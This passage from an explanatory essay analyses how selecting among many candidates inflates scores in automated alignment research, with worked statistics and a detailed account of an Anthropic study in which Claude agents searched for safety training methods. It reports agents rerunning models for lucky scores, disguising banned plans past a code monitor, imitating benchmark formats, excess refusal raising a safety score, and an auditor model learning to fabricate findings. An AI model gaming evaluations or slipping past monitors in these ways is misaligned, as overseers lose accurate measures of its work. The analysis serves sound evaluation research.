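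Suppose the invented pipeline just picked the proposal the judges marked highest out of 1,024, with *σ* = 10 points and *b* = 0.

| Panel | Variance of the average error | Limit on expected overstatement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 judge | 100 | 37 points |
| 4 judges, correlation 0.5 | 62.5 | 29 points |
| Unlimited judges, correlation 0.5 | 50 | 26 points |
| 4 independent judges | 25 | 19 points |

The four correlated judges are equivalent to 1.6 independent ones. The formula multiplies *v* by ln *K*, so using all four lowers the limit as much as keeping one judge and cutting the pool from 1,024 proposals to 76.

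Disagreement between the judges can't reveal the error they share. Suppose every judge gives 10 extra points to proposals that cite many papers. The scores would be the same if those proposals really were 10 points better. Afrin and Shihab prove the general case: adding any quantity to true quality and subtracting it from every judge's error leaves all the scores unchanged. Judges who agree closely may therefore all be wrong, while wide disagreement may do little harm if the judges' errors are independent and averaging removes most of them.

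Only an outside measure of quality can distinguish the two cases, and a stronger model is an imperfect measure. If its scores contain random errors, the calculation counts them as errors the panel shares. Two outside measures with independent errors would solve the problem, but they are hard to find. The two reward models that Afrin and Shihab tried for this purpose had a rank correlation of 0.42 on GSM8K and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, so at least one was a poor guide to quality on the open-ended prompts.

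Their audits of real reward models suggest that shared error is large. A panel of four judges from three model families was equivalent to only about 1.5 independent judges. In best-of-32 selection, going from one judge to four reduced the overstatement from 1.19 to 0.80 for one generator and from 1.27 to 0.69 for another, on a standardized scale. The loss in true quality from not picking the best answer fell less, from 1.80 to 1.62 and from 1.72 to 1.45. The audit used another reward model's score as the measure of true quality.

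A second audit used GSM8K, where the correct answers are known, and tested every possible panel drawn from five judges. The full panel picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than single judges on average, and it overstated by 0.107 less on a scale from 0 to 1. None of the more elaborate ways of combining the scores picked correct answers measurably more often than a plain average did. The generator solved only 3% of the problems on a given attempt, so there were few correct answers to find.

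### What the count still limits

People who count candidates can point out that *K* is in the ensemble formula too. Afrin and Shihab also show that, for a fixed scorer with light-tailed errors, the selected candidate's true quality is on average at most 2√(2*v* ln *K*) below the best available. The number of candidates therefore does limit the damage in this case, but squaring it raises the limit by only 41%.

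Bounded errors require no assumption about tails. Wahi shows that when all errors lie within a range of width *M*, selection can change the average error by at most *M*√(KL/2), with the KL divergence in nats. This limit is useful only for mild selection, because it exceeds *M* above 2 nats, which best-of-*n* reaches at about 20 candidates.

The number of bits of selection still limits the score under some heavy-tailed errors. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers errors whose chance of exceeding *x* falls like exp(−*x*^*θ*), where *θ* is 2 for normal errors and below 1 for heavy tails. Under best-of-*n*, the score can rise at most in proportion to (ln *n*)^(1/*θ*). Doubling the number of bits therefore quadruples the limit when *θ* = ½, compared with a 41% increase for normal errors, but the limit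 remains finite. Best-of-*n* can't produce the extreme distributions in Kwa and colleagues' KL result, because it makes no output more than *n* times as likely as before.

When the scorer's errors have heavy tails, a bounded information total from view two does not guarantee a bounded bias. Zhang, Li and colleagues describe a search over *n* candidates that usually picks one at random but, with a probability proportional to 1/ln *n*, picks the one with the largest error. As *n* grows, the mutual information between the choice and the errors stays bounded, but with heavy tails the average bias grows without limit.

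In these results, the count still matters, but less than the scorer. The count determines how fast the limit grows, and the scorer determines the size of the limit in benchmark points. Like the ceilings in view one, these results may fail once a model writes new candidates in response to earlier scores. Afrin and Shihab extend their bound to such searches, but only if the errors still average zero and have light tails given the search's full history.

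### What to measure about the scorer

The scorer's errors matter among the candidates that score high enough to win a search of the planned size. With best-of-64, about half of all winners come from the top 1% of scores, but a random sample of 100 candidates contains only about one from that group. Gui and colleagues therefore propose measuring how much the true quality of the top-scoring candidates exceeds the average for all candidates. If the difference is negative, selecting that hard does more harm than good. The sample has to be as large as the planned search, because a fault confined to the top thousandth of scores has little effect until the search reaches about 1,000 candidates.

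Across the 65 combinations, this measurement predicted almost perfectly where a limit on the number of answers would help, with an AUC of 0.983 (1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing). The share of pairs that the scorer ranked correctly did nearly as well, at 0.972, so this simpler check may be enough for searches as short as 32 answers. The spread of the scores, which can be measured without knowing true quality, had an AUC of only 0.355. For a search of any length, it also helps to check whether errors are larger among bad candidates than good ones, because that difference makes even normally distributed errors harmful.

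Reliable measurements of this kind need a lot of data. Afrin and Shihab derived a guarantee that requires only bounded scores and two suitable outside measures, then applied it to 80 pairs of GSM8K answers. In all 855 cases, the guaranteed limit was no tighter than the width of the scale. They estimate that a useful limit would take about 100,000 pairs. Collecting that many may be feasible for school mathematics, where a program can check each answer, but a pipeline that looks for safer training methods would have to train and assess a model for each method.

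## View five: keep a test that no stage has used

On the fifth view, there is no need to total the selection pressure if the finished method is checked on a test that no stage has used for selection. That check takes only one trained model, while measuring a scorer's errors over a whole search may take thousands.

Suppose the invented pipeline reports a method that scores 88, and the developers have kept back 400 items of the same kind. If the method scores 81 on those, the search inflated its score by about 7 points, with a standard error of about 2. This estimate needs no trial count or transcript, and it doesn't assume that errors are normally distributed. It also covers all the stages, including refinement. No stage could have favoured methods that happen to suit the kept-back items, so the average error on them is zero however hard the pipeline selected.

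The drop does not show which stage caused the inflation. New items of the same kind also detect only luck, so the refuse-everything method from view two would still get full marks on them. A different kind of test can detect that fault, but a lower score on it may just mean that it is harder.

### The selections in Anthropic's study

Chen, Wen and Kirchner used both kinds of test in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a study Anthropic published in August 2026. They asked whether AI agents could find training methods that reduce ten alignment failures in small open language models. The failures included deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's stated belief) and prompt injection (obeying instructions planted in the material a model is processing).

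Five agents, all instances of Claude Opus 4.8, worked on one failure at a time for up to 48 hours. An agent would read a shared literature survey and a leaderboard of earlier results, rank a few ideas and write up the top one. Once a monitor approved the code, the agent trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one GPU and sent it to a separate evaluator. The agents proposed 1,601 methods in all, from 44 for reward hacking to more than 200 for sycophancy.

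For each safety benchmark, the evaluator calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score the method had closed:

closed fraction = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

The overall score was the geometric mean of these fractions over three to five benchmarks, so a method scored zero overall if even one benchmark showed no improvement.

| Step | Basis for the decision | Strength of the selection |
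|---|---|---|
| Choice of idea | the agent's own ranking | one of a few ideas |
| Code approval | rules against using benchmark data or copying a stronger model | pass or fail |
| Capability check | three tests of general ability | pass or fail |
| Hill-climbing (repeatedly building on what scores well) | three to five safety benchmarks | about 150 scored methods down to 3 |
| Choice among the leaders | a held-out benchmark | 3 down to 1 |
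| Final test | Petri, an automated audit | none |

The measures in the last three rows have different roles. The agents saw their scores on the hill-climbing benchmarks and tried to raise them. They never saw the held-out benchmark, but the researchers used it to choose among the leaders, which makes it a validation set. Petri is the test because nobody selected on it. In a Petri audit, one model invents scenarios to provoke the misbehaviour, and a judge model rates the worst behaviour in the conversation from 1 (safe) to 10.

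Hill-climbing contributed about 5.6 bits of selection pressure, and the choice among the leaders contributed 1.6 bits. These figures leave out the effects of the agents' own rankings and of agents building on one another's code.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the best hill-climbing score is "biased upwards by taking a maximum over noisy evaluations". To estimate the bias roughly, assume three benchmarks with 200 items each, the study's average size. If the untrained model passes 50% of the items and each of 150 methods truly passes 75%, every method closes half the gap, but the highest-scoring one would appear to close about 59% of it. The real inflation is probably smaller, because the methods differed in quality.

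This bias matters for the comparison with people. The researchers also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours for each idea but could not revise it after seeing results. On all seven failures for which people submitted ideas, the best automated method beat the best human idea, but it was selected from about 150 methods, while the human idea was selected from at most seven.

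*Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, Anthropic's shorter account of the study, makes a comparison that favours the agents more. On deception, it reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human researchers 20%, but the first figure averages only the winning methods from several runs, while the second averages all six human ideas. When Anthropic compares the agents' best method with the best human idea, the agents' method is ahead by only 20%.

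### Reruns and small losses

After the runs, a monitor searched the agents' transcripts for cheating, and Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the suspicious ones. It flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods. In 26 cases, the agent had rerun the same model hoping for a better score, which one agent called "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Ten involved training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and eight involved disguising a banned plan (some fell into more than one group). Only one flagged method, a lucky rerun of a method that already worked, reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none became a reported method.

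Reruns add chances to get lucky that a count of candidates misses. They don't bias scores on an unused test, because a model that got lucky on the old items is no more likely than any other to get lucky on the new ones.

The capability check lets through drops smaller than about 11 to 13 points. It rejects a method only if the 95% confidence interval for its score lies entirely below the untrained model's interval. Each benchmark has 200 or 300 questions, so each interval extends about 6 points either way.

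On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, all ten reported methods scored below the untrained model, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. No drop was large enough to fail the check, but a drop in all ten is hard to attribute to chance. The true losses may be slightly larger than measured, because the check had already removed methods that scored badly on the same questions.

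### What the unused tests showed

The top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark for all ten failures. This comparison involves no selection on the held-out benchmark, because it uses the leaderboard's top method, not the one Chen and colleagues later chose by its held-out result. If the methods had no real effect, ten wins out of ten would happen about once in 1,000 tries.

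In the Petri audits, which lasted one, three or five turns, the selected methods were safer than the untrained models for almost every failure and length. But methods with similar leaderboard scores can differ widely in how much they improve audit results. The best deception method closed 82% of the gap on the hill-climbing benchmarks, and the best prompt-injection method closed 79%. In three-turn audits, the method selected for deception lowered the Petri score from 7.5 to 5.7, which is 28% of the way to a perfect 1. The method selected for prompt injection lowered it from 8.7 to 2.1, or 86% of the way. The difference between 82% and 28% does not measure inflation, because benchmarks and audits use different scales.

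For these two failures, Chen and colleagues also audited methods from lower down the leaderboard, with 100 audits for each.

| Place on the leaderboard | Petri score, deception | Petri score, prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| 1st percentile | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Selected method | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Nearly all the improvement came from reaching the middle of the leaderboard. For deception, the selected method did no better than the middling one. The researchers suggest that nothing more can be learned from the benchmarks, that small models with 30 minutes of training may be close to their limit, or that returns may be diminishing but not yet zero. The winner's curse would produce the same pattern, because part of the leaders' advantage would be luck that did not carry over to the audit. Four methods for each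 of two failures are too few to distinguish between these explanations.

Another experiment shows how badly a score can mislead when the search optimizes only one benchmark. Three teams of eight agents worked on jailbreaks (disguised harmful requests), and each team optimized a different benchmark. The median agent's best method closed 69%, 24% and 79% of the gap on the three benchmarks. When the researchers tested each team's winner on the three other measures in the suite, the average change was within 0.03 of zero on a 0-to-1 scale.

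The winning method in an earlier Anthropic experiment also failed on a test that the search had not used. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* describes how nine Claude agents searched for ways to train a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one. They easily beat the human baseline. According to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, the effect vanished when Anthropic tried the winning method on its own production models. That result alone doesn't establish whether the original gain was specific to the test or real but limited to the models in the experiment.

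### When the audit became the score

Chen and colleagues also ran three searches on larger models, and in these the agents tried to raise the Petri score itself. Two used open models, one with 32 billion parameters and the other with 72 billion. In each, twelve agents worked for a week on ten safety dimensions at once, with 548 audit conversations for every submission. The average Petri score fell from 6.20 to 4.92 on the smaller model and from 6.54 to 4.30 on the larger one.

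In the third search, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best solution closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model.

The study reports no test that was kept out of selection for any of the three searches. Each submission had to pass further checks, such as that the model did not refuse harmless requests more often or show more awareness of being tested, but these checks were also part of the selection. The 65% is the best of more than 50 attempts on the audit that produced it, so it isn't a clean estimate of how close the result came to the released model.

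The researchers chose Petri because the usual benchmarks would have required 30 to 50 evaluations for every submission. That is a good reason not to use them during the search, but a final test only has to evaluate the winning submission, so the researchers could have used the benchmarks from the main study for it.

The check on harmless requests shows why a final test would have been useful. Refusing more was the easiest way to raise the safety score. On the 32-billion-parameter model, the highest-scoring submission reached 48.0 but failed this check, and the best that passed scored 21.6. A submission failed only if its whole confidence interval lay above the untrained model's limit. Both winning submissions had measured refusal rates above the limit and passed because the lower ends of their intervals just reached it. When hundreds of submissions compete and the check is noisy, the winner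 will often be one that refuses slightly too much and got a lucky measurement.

Petri is harder to memorize than a fixed list of questions because the auditing model improvises. However, that model's habits and the judge's preferences stay the same across audits, and a long search can exploit them. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) rewarded an auditing model for how concerning its findings were, using a score derived from Petri, and the model learned to manufacture alarming findings. This is only indirect evidence about the three searches, because the auditor, not the model under audit, was gaming the score.

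### How a test gets used up

A test has been used once its result guides the next choice. Suppose each useless method has a 5% chance of passing the final test by luck, and developers respond to every failure by submitting the next-best method. After 14 useless methods, the chance that one has passed is about even.

Agents can select on a "held-out" metric if a leaderboard shows every submission's result on it, even though they never see the test items. If the metric is noisy, they can resubmit the same work until it scores well.

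Part of the evidence in Anthropic's study has a mild form of this problem. Chen and colleagues used the held-out benchmark to test whether the selected methods worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. The models were new, but the benchmark had already been used to help choose the methods. Any method that happened to suit its items may have kept some of that advantage. The Petri audits of the larger models don't have this problem.

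Publication also uses up a test. The study names its held-out benchmarks, and its code is public. The agents search the web for relevant papers, so if a team repeats the experiment with the same benchmarks, the agents may already know which ones to expect.

Still, one use does not ruin a test. A single choice among three methods raises the possible error on 400 items from 6.8 to 7.7 points, by the description-length bound in view two. Developers can also keep several tests in reserve and move to a new one whenever they return to the search after seeing a result. Keeping a reserve is expensive if every test needs new items and careful validation, so it makes sense to use cheaper benchmarks during the search and save the expensive ones for the end.

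### Blind spots that tests share

An unused test can be wrong in the same way as the scorer, as the held-out years were for Gençay's planted trading strategy. In a less obvious case from Anthropic's study, one team of agents optimized a single prompt-injection benchmark, Open Prompt Injection, and its winning method closed 70.9% of the gap there. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks, the same method widened the gap by 11.9% and closed 2.0% of it, respectively. But it closed 69.4% on InjecAgent, which the main study used as its held-out benchmark for this failure. Developers who had kept only InjecAgent in reserve would have concluded that the method worked generally.

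*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, 2026) examines the wider problem of combining evidence with correlated errors into an overall assessment of whether a new model is safe enough to deploy. In its example, ten papers each give evidence that a model is not secretly pursuing its own goals. If all ten depend on the same unproven theory of how models behave, they can all be wrong together, and anyone who treats them as independent will be far too confident.

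For example, suppose each of two tests passes 10% of unsafe methods. If their mistakes are independent, only 1% of unsafe methods pass both. But suppose 5% of unsafe methods exploit a blind spot the tests share, and the remaining mistakes are independent. Then about 5.3% pass both, even though each test still passes only 10%. With ten such tests, one unsafe method in ten billion would pass them all if the mistakes were independent, but 5% would pass if all ten tests shared the blind spot.

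Bowkis and colleagues identify three sources of shared error: the agents share weights and training data, the human reviewers share biases, and the research relies on common assumptions and methods. All three could apply to Anthropic's study. Claude models proposed the methods, approved the code, conducted the audits and judged them. The researchers also chose held-out benchmarks that test the same mechanism as the hill-climbing benchmarks. For deception, that mechanism was lying under pressure. These benchmarks are a sensible way to test whether a fix works in new situations, but a method can pass them without affecting lying on instruction.

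Shared error can also change without warning. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of a model that learns to manipulate its own training, which invalidates every paper that assumed it couldn't. Results can depend on one another as a group even when no two are correlated, so checking them in pairs is not enough.

In practice, developers can make the unused test as different from the scorer as possible, with other scenarios, another format and a judge from another model family. Bowkis and colleagues also suggest explicitly mapping how pieces of evidence depend on each other, and having one team hide errors in a body of research while another tries to find them. In a pipeline, developers could plant methods with known faults and count how many the final test catches. This would measure the catch rate for faults they thought of, but give little evidence about the rest. Even known faults can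 be hard to catch. Rosu and Wang cite a benchmark on which automated auditing systems largely failed against deliberately hardened models.

### Research without a final test

For some questions, there is no test to keep back. Bowkis and colleagues point out that developers cannot safely give an advanced model the chance to do serious harm and see whether it does. Developers have to rely on substitutes, such as honesty evaluations and experiments on weaker models, and judge how much they can learn from these. The researchers call such judgements "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", meaning tasks that lack clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed.

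Chen and colleagues accept this limit. Their results apply to failures that benchmarks or automated audits can already measure, and a new or very rare failure may have no benchmark. In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) separates running experiments towards a given goal from the conceptual work of deciding what the goal is and how to measure it. He counts benchmark design as conceptual work, although it is often the hardest part of empirical research. In Anthropic's study, people designed the benchmarks. A pipeline that also wrote its own final test could build the same mistake into both the method and the test.

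One reply is to use automated research to improve the tests. Carlsmith (2025) proposes in *Can we safely automate alignment research* that agents do a huge amount of empirical work on evaluation methods, including ways to detect scheming and to predict how training generalizes. This seems promising where researchers can create the fault themselves and check whether a method finds it. For faults they can't create or recognize, they also have no unused test for checking the new evaluation method.

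Bowkis and colleagues suggest two substitutes with known answers. Researchers could give agents problems that people solved after the agents' training data ended, or have non-experts supervise work that an expert can mark. Both can measure how often an agent or a review process gets hard questions wrong, but not the error in a particular new result. Researchers using a pipeline on a new question would therefore have to rely on a general error rate and assume that their question is no harder than the ones with known answers.

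## Does a second stage with the same scorer add pressure?

The hypothetical pipeline selects on the same benchmark when it ranks, refines and makes its final choice. A method that the benchmark overrates can therefore gain an advantage at each stage. Whether these errors compound depends on what the pipeline reuses, because "the same scorer" can mean four different things.

### Four ways to score twice

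A pipeline can reuse its stored scores, rerun the candidates on the same test items, test them on fresh items from the same benchmark, or switch to a different scorer that makes some of the same mistakes.

The simplest case is when both stages use the same stored scores. If a filter keeps the 128 highest of 1,024 scores, a final choice on those scores picks the highest of all. A single choice from the whole pool would have picked the same candidate, so splitting the selection into stages adds no pressure. View one's addition rule gives the correct total, since 3 bits for the filter and 7 for the final choice make 10. In the invented pipeline, the last refinement round and the final choice work this way, together picking the best of 64 variants on scores that already exist.

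A fresh run on the same items changes only some of the luck in a score. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) separates prediction noise, which arises because a model answers the same question differently on different runs, from data noise, which depends on which questions happen to be in the test. Averaging over runs reduces the prediction noise but leaves the data noise unchanged.

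Because an unusually hard set of questions lowers every model's score, Wang measured the noise in the difference between two models' scores. Across more than 100,000 pairs of models, prediction noise was usually larger than data noise. On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, the standard error from data noise was typically less than half the standard error from prediction noise. At that ratio, less than a fifth of the variance would carry over to a second run. Developers can therefore often remove much of the luck without writing new questions. However, the proportions depend on the settings. On another test, CRUXEval, data noise was larger when the models' answers varied little between runs. Wang's data come only from tests with right and wrong answers.

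| What the second stage uses | New luck | Old luck, if the pipeline averages the scores | Errors selected twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored scores | none | stays | none, because the two steps make one selection |
| Fresh run, same items | from the new answers | luck with answers shrinks, luck with items stays | luck with items, faults of the benchmark |
| Fresh items, same benchmark | from new answers and new items | both shrink | faults of the benchmark |
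| Different scorer | from the new scorer | shrinks where the errors differ | faults the scorers share |

If the candidate is a training method, its score also depends on luck in the training run. In the invented pipeline, this luck contributes 1.5 points, and it changes only if the pipeline trains the model again.

### What a second score is worth

The two-variable model from the first section shows how much the overlap between errors matters. Give each of 1,024 candidates two scores. True quality has variance 1, each error has variance 1, and the two errors have correlation *r*. If the pipeline chooses on the average of the two scores, the error of that average has variance (1 + *r*)/2, and the winner's expected quality is

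3.25 / √(1 + (1 + *r*)/2)

where 3.25 is the expected maximum of 1,024 standard normal draws. The winner's expected error is (1 + *r*)/2 times its expected quality.

| Correlation between the errors | Winner's true quality | Winner's error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (stored scores) | 2.30 | 2.30 |
| 0.5 | 2.46 | 1.84 |
| 0 (fully independent scores) | 2.65 | 1.33 |

All three rows describe choosing one candidate from 1,024, which is 10 bits of selection. An independent second score cuts the winner's error by 42% and raises its quality by 15%, so scoring twice can reduce the effect of the scorer's errors without weakening the selection. This works because the pipeline averages the scores. Keeping only the higher score, as Anthropic's agents tried to do when they reran the same model, selects for lucky runs.

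### When only the survivors get a second score

In a real two-stage filter, only candidates that passed the first stage get a second score. Suppose the pipeline scores all 1,024 candidates, keeps the best 128 and scores only those again. This takes 1,152 scorings, compared with 2,048 for scoring every candidate twice. The result depends on what the pipeline does with the first-stage scores.

| Final choice among the 128 based on | Winner's quality, *r* = 0 | Winner's quality, *r* = 0.5 |
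|---|---|---|
| First score only | 2.30 | 2.30 |
| Second score only | 2.44 | 2.31 |
| Average of both | 2.65 | 2.46 |

Choosing on the average of the two scores gives nearly the same result as scoring the whole pool twice, because the candidate with the best average almost always has a first score in the top 128. Choosing on the second score alone loses part of the benefit when the errors are independent, and nearly all of it when their correlation is 0.5.

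The filter also makes the first score less informative. The first score has a correlation of 0.71 with true quality across the whole pool, but only 0.39 among the 128 survivors, because they all scored well and many of them were lucky. A new score with an independent error has a correlation of 0.61 with the survivors' true quality, so it is the better guide if the pipeline can use only one score.

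### What plant breeders worked out

Plant breeders face the same problem when they test many new varieties in field plots and grow the most promising ones again the next year. *The Efficiency and Robustness of Screening Procedures* (Young, 1968) surveys the theory that grew out of a 1951 paper by W. G. Cochran. Cochran fixed the total amount of testing and the share of varieties to accept, then looked for the rule that gives the highest average true yield among the accepted varieties. The best rule accepts every variety whose expected true yield, given its test results, is above a cut-off.

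Cochran found that two-stage selection gained the most when the first stage kept about the square root of the final fraction. D. J. Finney later suggested, as a general rule, keeping the same fraction at every stage and dividing the testing equally between stages. Under this rule, a two-stage pipeline choosing one of 1,024 candidates would keep 32 and then 1, which is 5 bits at each stage. The 32 finalists would share half the testing, so each would get 32 times as much as a first-stage candidate.

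According to Young, carrying the first-stage results forward added only a little to the breeders' gains. In the two-score example, it raises the winner's quality from 2.44 to 2.65. The improvement is larger in the example because its two scores are equally accurate, whereas a breeder's second trial is usually much more accurate than the first. A pipeline that retests its survivors with a test of the same size should keep the old scores, but one that uses a far larger second test loses little by dropping them.

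Breeders also have an equivalent of data noise. A variety may happen to suit one year's weather, and planting more plots that year will not reveal this. Young represents the effect as an extra error variance that more plots do not reduce. A new season gives the variety different weather, just as fresh items give a model different questions. Most of the theory leaves this effect out, and R. N. Curnow, who also contributed to the theory, considered this its most unrealistic assumption.

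Finney concluded that, for a fixed amount of testing, using more than three or four stages gained little. Robinson (1984) later developed computer programs to compare sequences of trials and applied them to the official testing of cereal varieties in the UK.

### When another stage makes the result worse

Adding a stage can lower the quality of what gets through. Lagziel and Lehrer (2022) prove this in *Dynamic screening* for a process with a fixed overall quota, where each stage rescores the survivors with a new, independent error and selects using only the new score.

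In their example, a government has enough preventive treatment for 5% of a population. Each person's risk is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and a test measures it with an error of up to 0.25 either way. The government can treat the top 5% on this test, or it can send the top 10% to a second test, with an error of up to 0.20, and treat the higher-scoring half. Although the second test is more accurate, adding it lowers the average risk of the people treated from 0.925 to 0.922.

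The loss is small, but its cause is general. For the second test to reject anyone, the first has to let more people through than a single test would. A single test gives the treatment to nobody with a risk below about 0.78, but with two tests a lucky person with a risk of 0.70 can get it. Lagziel and Lehrer call this "self-induced slack". They prove that for a strict enough quota, one stage beats two, meaning that a larger share of those accepted lie above any given level of quality. This holds even if the second test is more accurate, provided that it neither passes almost everyone nor does most of the rejecting. For a lenient enough quota, two equally accurate stages with the same threshold beat one.

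A research pipeline has a very strict quota, but it can avoid the loss by keeping its first-stage scores. If the second score were useless, the pipeline could ignore it and choose on the first, so a sensible use of both can't do worse than one stage. The theorem also assumes that errors have a maximum size, so a high enough score proves that a candidate is good, and a stricter first cut makes use of this. Normal errors have no maximum, and in the two-score example a second stage that ignores the first-stage scores still raises quality from 2.30 to 2.44.

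Lagziel and Lehrer also prove that a very large number of stages leads to perfect selection, as if the scores had no error, even when no stage is more accurate than the last. Each stage then removes only a few clearly poor candidates. Reducing 1,024 candidates to one over 100 stages would mean keeping about 93% at each stage and doing roughly 15,000 scorings in total. Finney's limit of three or four stages is consistent with this because he divided a fixed amount of testing between the stages, while Lagziel and Lehrer add more testing with each new stage.

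The proof assumes a new error at every stage. If the pipeline reran the same 400 items 100 times, it would end up with the candidate that scores highest on those items, even if part of that score came from luck with the questions.

### Keep the judge or switch?

Model judges are easy to rerun, so a pipeline can use one judge for both the filter and the final choice. But a second score from the same judge may add little. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, examined judges on four datasets and found that sampling a judge repeatedly helps little when its errors are correlated. Replacing the judge with a newer or larger one changed the scores but did not reliably improve them. Among neighbouring sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 model, only the step from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters gave a robust gain. Stronger judges were still biased by an answer's position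 or length, but less so.

A second score can also depend on the first if the judge sees the earlier score. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) tested this by attaching a randomly chosen earlier score to answers that a judge was about to score from 0 to 5. The judge was not told that the earlier scores were random. All of them were below the pass mark of 4, as they would be in a pipeline that sends rejected work back for revision. The study concludes that earlier scores make the new score less independent. If a shared log includes past scores, the second score could therefore partly repeat the first.

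Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Predict the Reward, Not the World* that a judge that gathers no new evidence can't beat the best decision its existing information supports, however long it reasons. More reasoning may bring the judge closer to that limit, but only running the candidate can raise it. In one agent they tested, a judge picks which programs to run, and running them then checks its choices. Replacing that judge with one trained on the results of real runs raised the agent's mean score from 0.527 to 0.607.

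Switching judges after the selection shows how much of a winner's apparent lead depended on the original judges. In *When Agents Disagree*, Maryanskyy, Budnikov and Kaliyev (2026) had a judge pick the best answer from a team of different models on 42 tasks. A panel then compared the chosen answers with a single model's, and the chosen answers had a win rate of 0.810. When judges who had taken no part in any selection repeated the evaluation, win rates across the study shrank by 53% to 67%, though the ranking of the set-ups hardly changed. Some of the drop may be because the new judges call ties more readily. They called a tie in all 756 comparisons involving a team of copies of one model.

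Changing the judge's task may help as much as changing the judge. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested a judge on 5,000 prompts with four answers each. Its scores correlated with the reference labels at 0.47 overall but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt, and they tied in 67% of comparisons. Picking the answer the judge scored highest achieved only 21% of the improvement possible with perfect selection. With two answers per prompt, asking the judge to compare them directly raised this share from 21% to 61%. A pipeline could score a large pool one candidate at a time and then have the same judge compare the finalists in pairs.

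For benchmarks, a test at Meta suggests that reusing the search data for the final choice can be nearly harmless. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) describes a research agent that writes programs for 30 Kaggle competitions. The researchers set aside one part of the labelled data to guide the search and another for the final choice, and hid the labels of both from the agent. Choosing the final program on the search data instead made only a marginal difference to its result on the real test, even after 72 hours.

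A fixed evaluation that the agents could not run themselves did matter. When agents instead reported their own scores on their own splits of the data, their average position on the competition leaderboards was the 57th percentile after 24 hours and no better after 72 hours. With the full protocol, it was the 72nd percentile after 24 hours and the 76th after 72 hours. Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that what earlier work had called overfitting was mostly noise from inconsistent evaluation, though they expect that true overfitting could still appear in longer searches. Their comparison measures the quality of the chosen program, not how far its score overstates that quality, so it doesn't show that the search score would be safe to report.

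### Where the five views part

Counting discarded candidates gives 10 bits in all four cases, whatever the second stage uses to select. Lagziel and Lehrer mention the same sum of logarithms as a possible measure of the cost of screening, and note that it depends only on the overall quota. But in the two-score example, the winner's error ranges from 1.33 to 2.30 at the same 10 bits, so the count is not a complete measure of selection pressure.

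A bound based on counting information does depend on whether the second stage reuses the test items. For a fixed pool of 1,024 candidates and a 400-item test, the description-length bound on the error is 11.5 points, and rerunning the test on the same items doesn't change it. If the final choice uses 400 fresh items, the bound falls to 10.3 points, because only the choice among the 128 survivors depends on those items. The real error may be far smaller if the winning strategy has a short description, as Bertran and colleagues found for ordinary agent searches.

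The number of trials in an estimate of luck similarly changes from 1,024 to 128, but the formula cannot account for a rerun that shares only some of its luck with the first. The fourth view requires the correlation between the two scores' errors, which decides the two-score example, along with any faults that both scores share. The fifth view would still require a further score that no stage has used. When the final choice among the 128 uses only a second, independent score, that score overstates the winner's quality by about 2.0, compared with 2.3 for a single round.

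Developers could measure how much each of these differences matters in practice with one large table of scores. They would score about 1,000 finished candidates with two judges and on two sets of benchmark items, with two runs of each. They could then use the table to simulate every two-stage scheme and compare each winner's score with its result on a much larger reserved test. If the number of bits determines the overstatement, schemes that keep the same fractions should overstate quality equally. If the scorer's errors matter more, the overstatement should vary with the correlation between the scores' errors.

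The reserved test would use the most resources, because measuring an 80% pass rate to within a standard error of half a percentage point takes 6,400 items per candidate. Only the candidates that win under some scheme and a random sample large enough to estimate the correlations would need it.

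## How far do correlated candidates reduce the count?

The luck ceiling in view three treats every benchmark run as an independent trial. In practice, one model writes most of the candidates and one benchmark scores them, so they resemble one another, and a hundred of them may count as far fewer independent trials. The effective number of trials is the number of independent candidates that would have the same statistical effect, so it depends on which effect is measured. Across different measures, Gençay's estimates ranged from 6 to 44 for searches of about a hundred strategies.

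### Alike in quality or alike in error

Candidates can have similar true quality, as when ten proposals are variations on one training method. Their errors can also be correlated, as when a lucky choice of test items raises all their scores. Similar true quality makes the choice of winner depend more on luck, while correlated errors have the opposite effect.

Take the two-variable model from the first section, in which quality and error each have a variance of 1. Let *a* be the share of the quality variance that is common to the whole pool, and *r* the common share of the error variance. Whatever all the candidates have in common can't affect which of them wins, so only the remaining shares compete. If *m* is the expected maximum of *N* standard normal draws (2.51 for 100), then on average, relative to the rest of the pool,

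winner's quality = *m*(1 − *a*) / √((1 − *a*) + (1 − *r*))

winner's luck = *m*(1 − *r*) / √((1 − *a*) + (1 − *r*))

Hu and Tang derive an equivalent formula for rewrites of a prompt. For 100 candidates it gives:

| Quality in common | Error in common | Winner's quality | Winner's luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| half | none | 1.02 | 2.05 |
| none | half | 2.05 | 1.02 |
| half | half | 1.25 | 1.25 |
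| all | none | 0 | 2.51 |

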